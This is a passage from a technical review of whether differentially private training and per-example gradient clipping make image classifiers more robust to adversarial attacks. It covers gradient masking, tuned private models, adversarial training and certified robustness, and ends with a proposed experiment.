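Clipping alone made the custom network somewhat harder to attack. On LeNet, it reduced the attack's success within a distance of 2 but increased it within a distance of 1. Without noise, changing C from 1 to 10 made little difference. With σ = 3, the same change increased the attack's success within a distance of 1 from 40.9% to 91.5% on LeNet and from 26.0% to 93.6% on the custom network. DP-SGD scales its noise to C, so this change also multiplied the noise by ten, and the noise therefore seems to have caused most of the increase.

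A strong attack that uses gradients can also overstate a model's robustness. Boenisch and colleagues picked three settings that produce gradient masking, with σ = 2 and C between 5 and 7. These models looked more robust than the ordinary model under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which needed distances of 1.34 to 1.82 to fool them every time, compared with 1.20 for the ordinary model. But the boundary attack fooled them on 80.7% to 95.3% of images within a distance of 1, compared with 19.1% for the ordinary model. Most of the gradients in these three models were zero, and the rest were extremely large.

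Several checks can reveal gradient masking. An attack's success rate should keep rising with more steps or larger changes to the input, and should reach 100% if the changes have no limit. An attack that uses the model's gradients should also do better than one that uses only its decisions. If a model fails any of these checks, low success rates for gradient attacks are poor evidence that it is robust.

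### Settings that made private models more robust

Bu and Zhang (2022) argue in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* that earlier studies chose their settings badly. They used CIFAR-10 to train only the last layer of SimCLRv2, a network pretrained on unlabelled photographs. For each kind of training, they compared settings chosen for clean accuracy with settings chosen for accuracy under attack. The table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD, with attack sizes in units of 1/255 of the pixel range.

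| Training | Settings chosen for | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Accuracy | 94.55% | 59.56% | 15.99% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary | Robustness | 94.29% | 79.79% | 53.56% | 8.14% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 2 | Accuracy | 92.87% | 33.21% | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 2 | Robustness | 89.69% | 81.05% | 68.85% | 39.63% |

With the same privacy guarantee, accuracy against adversarial perturbations of size 4/255 was either 0.16% or 68.85%, depending on the learning rate and clipping threshold. Private training did worse than ordinary training when the settings for both were chosen for accuracy, consistent with the earlier studies. It did better with settings chosen for robustness, but lost 4.6 points of clean accuracy.

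These results don't look like gradient masking. The robust private model's accuracy at 4/255 was almost the same under single-step attacks, PGD and a stronger automatic version of PGD, ranging from 68.85% to 69.73%. However, all six attacks follow gradients, so they can't replace a gradient-free test like the boundary attack.

Bu and Zhang recommend small clipping thresholds and large learning rates. But at ε = 4 and ε = 8, their robust models used learning rates 8 and 32 times lower than the accurate ones. The product of learning rate and clipping threshold (ηC), which limits the length of a step before noise is added, was about 0.03 for the robust models and 0.4 for the accurate ones. Ordinary models were also more robust when trained at a lower learning rate. Part of the benefit may therefore come from moving the last layer less, which doesn't require clipping. Bu and Zhang report evidence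 against this explanation. When they compared models at different points in training, ordinary models could be more accurate or more robust than the private ones, but not both.

They also offer a theory of how clipping could help. Suppose each input is a single number, and two equally common classes centre on −1 and +1, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.8. The boundary with the fewest errors is at −0.50, close to the compact class. If an attacker can shift every input by 0.2, the best boundary moves to −0.36, farther from the compact class. Ordinary training pulls the boundary towards −0.50 because the spread-out class produces longer gradients. A very low clipping threshold removes this pull by making all the gradients equally long.

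The argument is incomplete, because when two classes are equally large and their gradients are equally long, the gradients cancel wherever the boundary is. Clipping then allows training to stop at the robust boundary but does not push it towards that boundary. In simulations of this kind of model, though, clipping without noise produced classifiers that were about as robust as ordinary ones, or more robust.

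The advantage doesn't extend to every dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, under attacks of 8/255, a private network trained with ε = 2 had 54.6% accuracy and an ordinary one had 47.2%. On MNIST, the private network was slightly worse, at 92.3% compared with 95.3%. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, Bu and Zhang trained every layer of an 11-million-parameter network to detect smiles. Under attacks of 2/255, its accuracy was about 1% with or without private training. They hadn't tuned those settings for robustness, but the result shows that clipping and noise don't provide it by default. Xu and Chen got a similar result on CIFAR-10 with C = 0.1 and ε = 3, where an attack of 4/255 cut a small network's accuracy from 58% to 3%.

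The disagreement persists in recent work. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites evidence that private training can make models vulnerable and evidence that private models can be robust.

### Combining clipping with adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training, which attacks the current model at every step and trains it on the altered inputs with their correct labels. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) calls it the most reliable known defence, but says it takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Versions that use a single-step attack need less computation but can lead to gradient masking, where the model resists only the attack it was trained on. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. In CIFAR-10 tests reported in *ExGrad* (2026), strengthening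 a common form of adversarial training called TRADES raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 50.23% to 53.12% but lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs from 84.94% to 82.40%.

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how adding per-example clipping without noise to adversarial training affects robustness. The closest evidence comes from slightly older studies that used full DP-SGD.

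In Bu and Zhang's last-layer experiment, adversarial training raised the private model's accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 68.85% to 75.56%, and its accuracy on clean images was 90.46%. Adversarial training without privacy did better, with 83.07% under attack and 93.42% on clean images. So private training lost its advantage over ordinary training once both used adversarial training, the standard defence.

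The losses were much larger when Luo and Li (2024), in *DeMem*, trained a ResNet-50 image classifier with PGD adversarial training. Adding DP-SGD with C = 10 and σ = 0.05 had these effects:

| Data | Clean accuracy, without → with DP-SGD | Accuracy under attack, without → with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.34% → 38.64% | 35.96% → 23.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.87% → 31.27% | 15.78% → 13.19% |

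The noise is large compared with a single clipped gradient, although Luo and Li describe it as small. A ResNet-50 has roughly 25 million parameters, and noise with standard deviation σC = 0.5 on each of them has a total length of about 2,500, while a clipped example contributes at most 10. The noise could easily account for the damage, and Luo and Li did not test clipping alone.

Anyone who combines the two methods also has to decide when to clip. If training uses several altered copies of an example and clips each copy's gradient separately, one original example can contribute several times the clipping limit C. *Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2023) averages the gradients of the original and its copies before clipping, so each original contributes at most C. This matters for poisoning as well as privacy, because a poisoned original would otherwise gain influence through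 its copies.

Wu and colleagues wanted certified robustness, a guarantee that no change below a certain size alters the prediction. They obtained it with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation s, and the two most common classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the prediction is safe against any change shorter than

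(s/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With s = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the safe distance is 0.32. Clipping doesn't appear in this formula. It can affect the guarantee only through the model it produces, and Wu and colleagues found that standard private training gave weak guarantees. Training on noisy or adversarial copies gave up to 2.5 times the certified accuracy of the best earlier private method on CIFAR-10. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses DP-SGD with C = 1 and σ = 3 in guarantees that cover poisoned training data and altered test inputs together.

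Clipping without noise has helped with images that are corrupted but not adversarial. *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026) studied models that keep training on the images they receive in use. Per-example clipping raised the average gain from this adaptation on corrupted images from 0.1% to 4.1%, while batch clipping made one of the adaptation methods worse. This clipping applies to parameter gradients computed from the test images, which a model with fixed parameters does not compute.

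### Testing clipping by itself

Boenisch and colleagues trained clipping-only models at two thresholds on handwritten digits. Researchers could run a more decisive experiment by training every layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier with per-example clipping and no noise, at thresholds ranging from one that shortens almost no gradients to one that shortens nearly all of them. They would need to retune the learning rate at each threshold, since it had a large effect in Bu and Zhang's tests, and repeat each run with several random starting values. They could compare the results with batch clipping, unclipped training, and unclipped training stopped early at the same clean accuracy. A second set of runs would add adversarial training to each version.

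The attacks should be adaptive, which here means designed to get around masked gradients. They should optimise against the model's scores as well as its loss, take many steps from several random starting points, and include the boundary attack and adversarial examples made on other models. An image should count as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. If clipped models are more robust than early-stopped ones at the same clean accuracy, clipping itself improves robustness. If they are more robust only than fully trained models, stopping early would give the same protection without computing per-example gradients.
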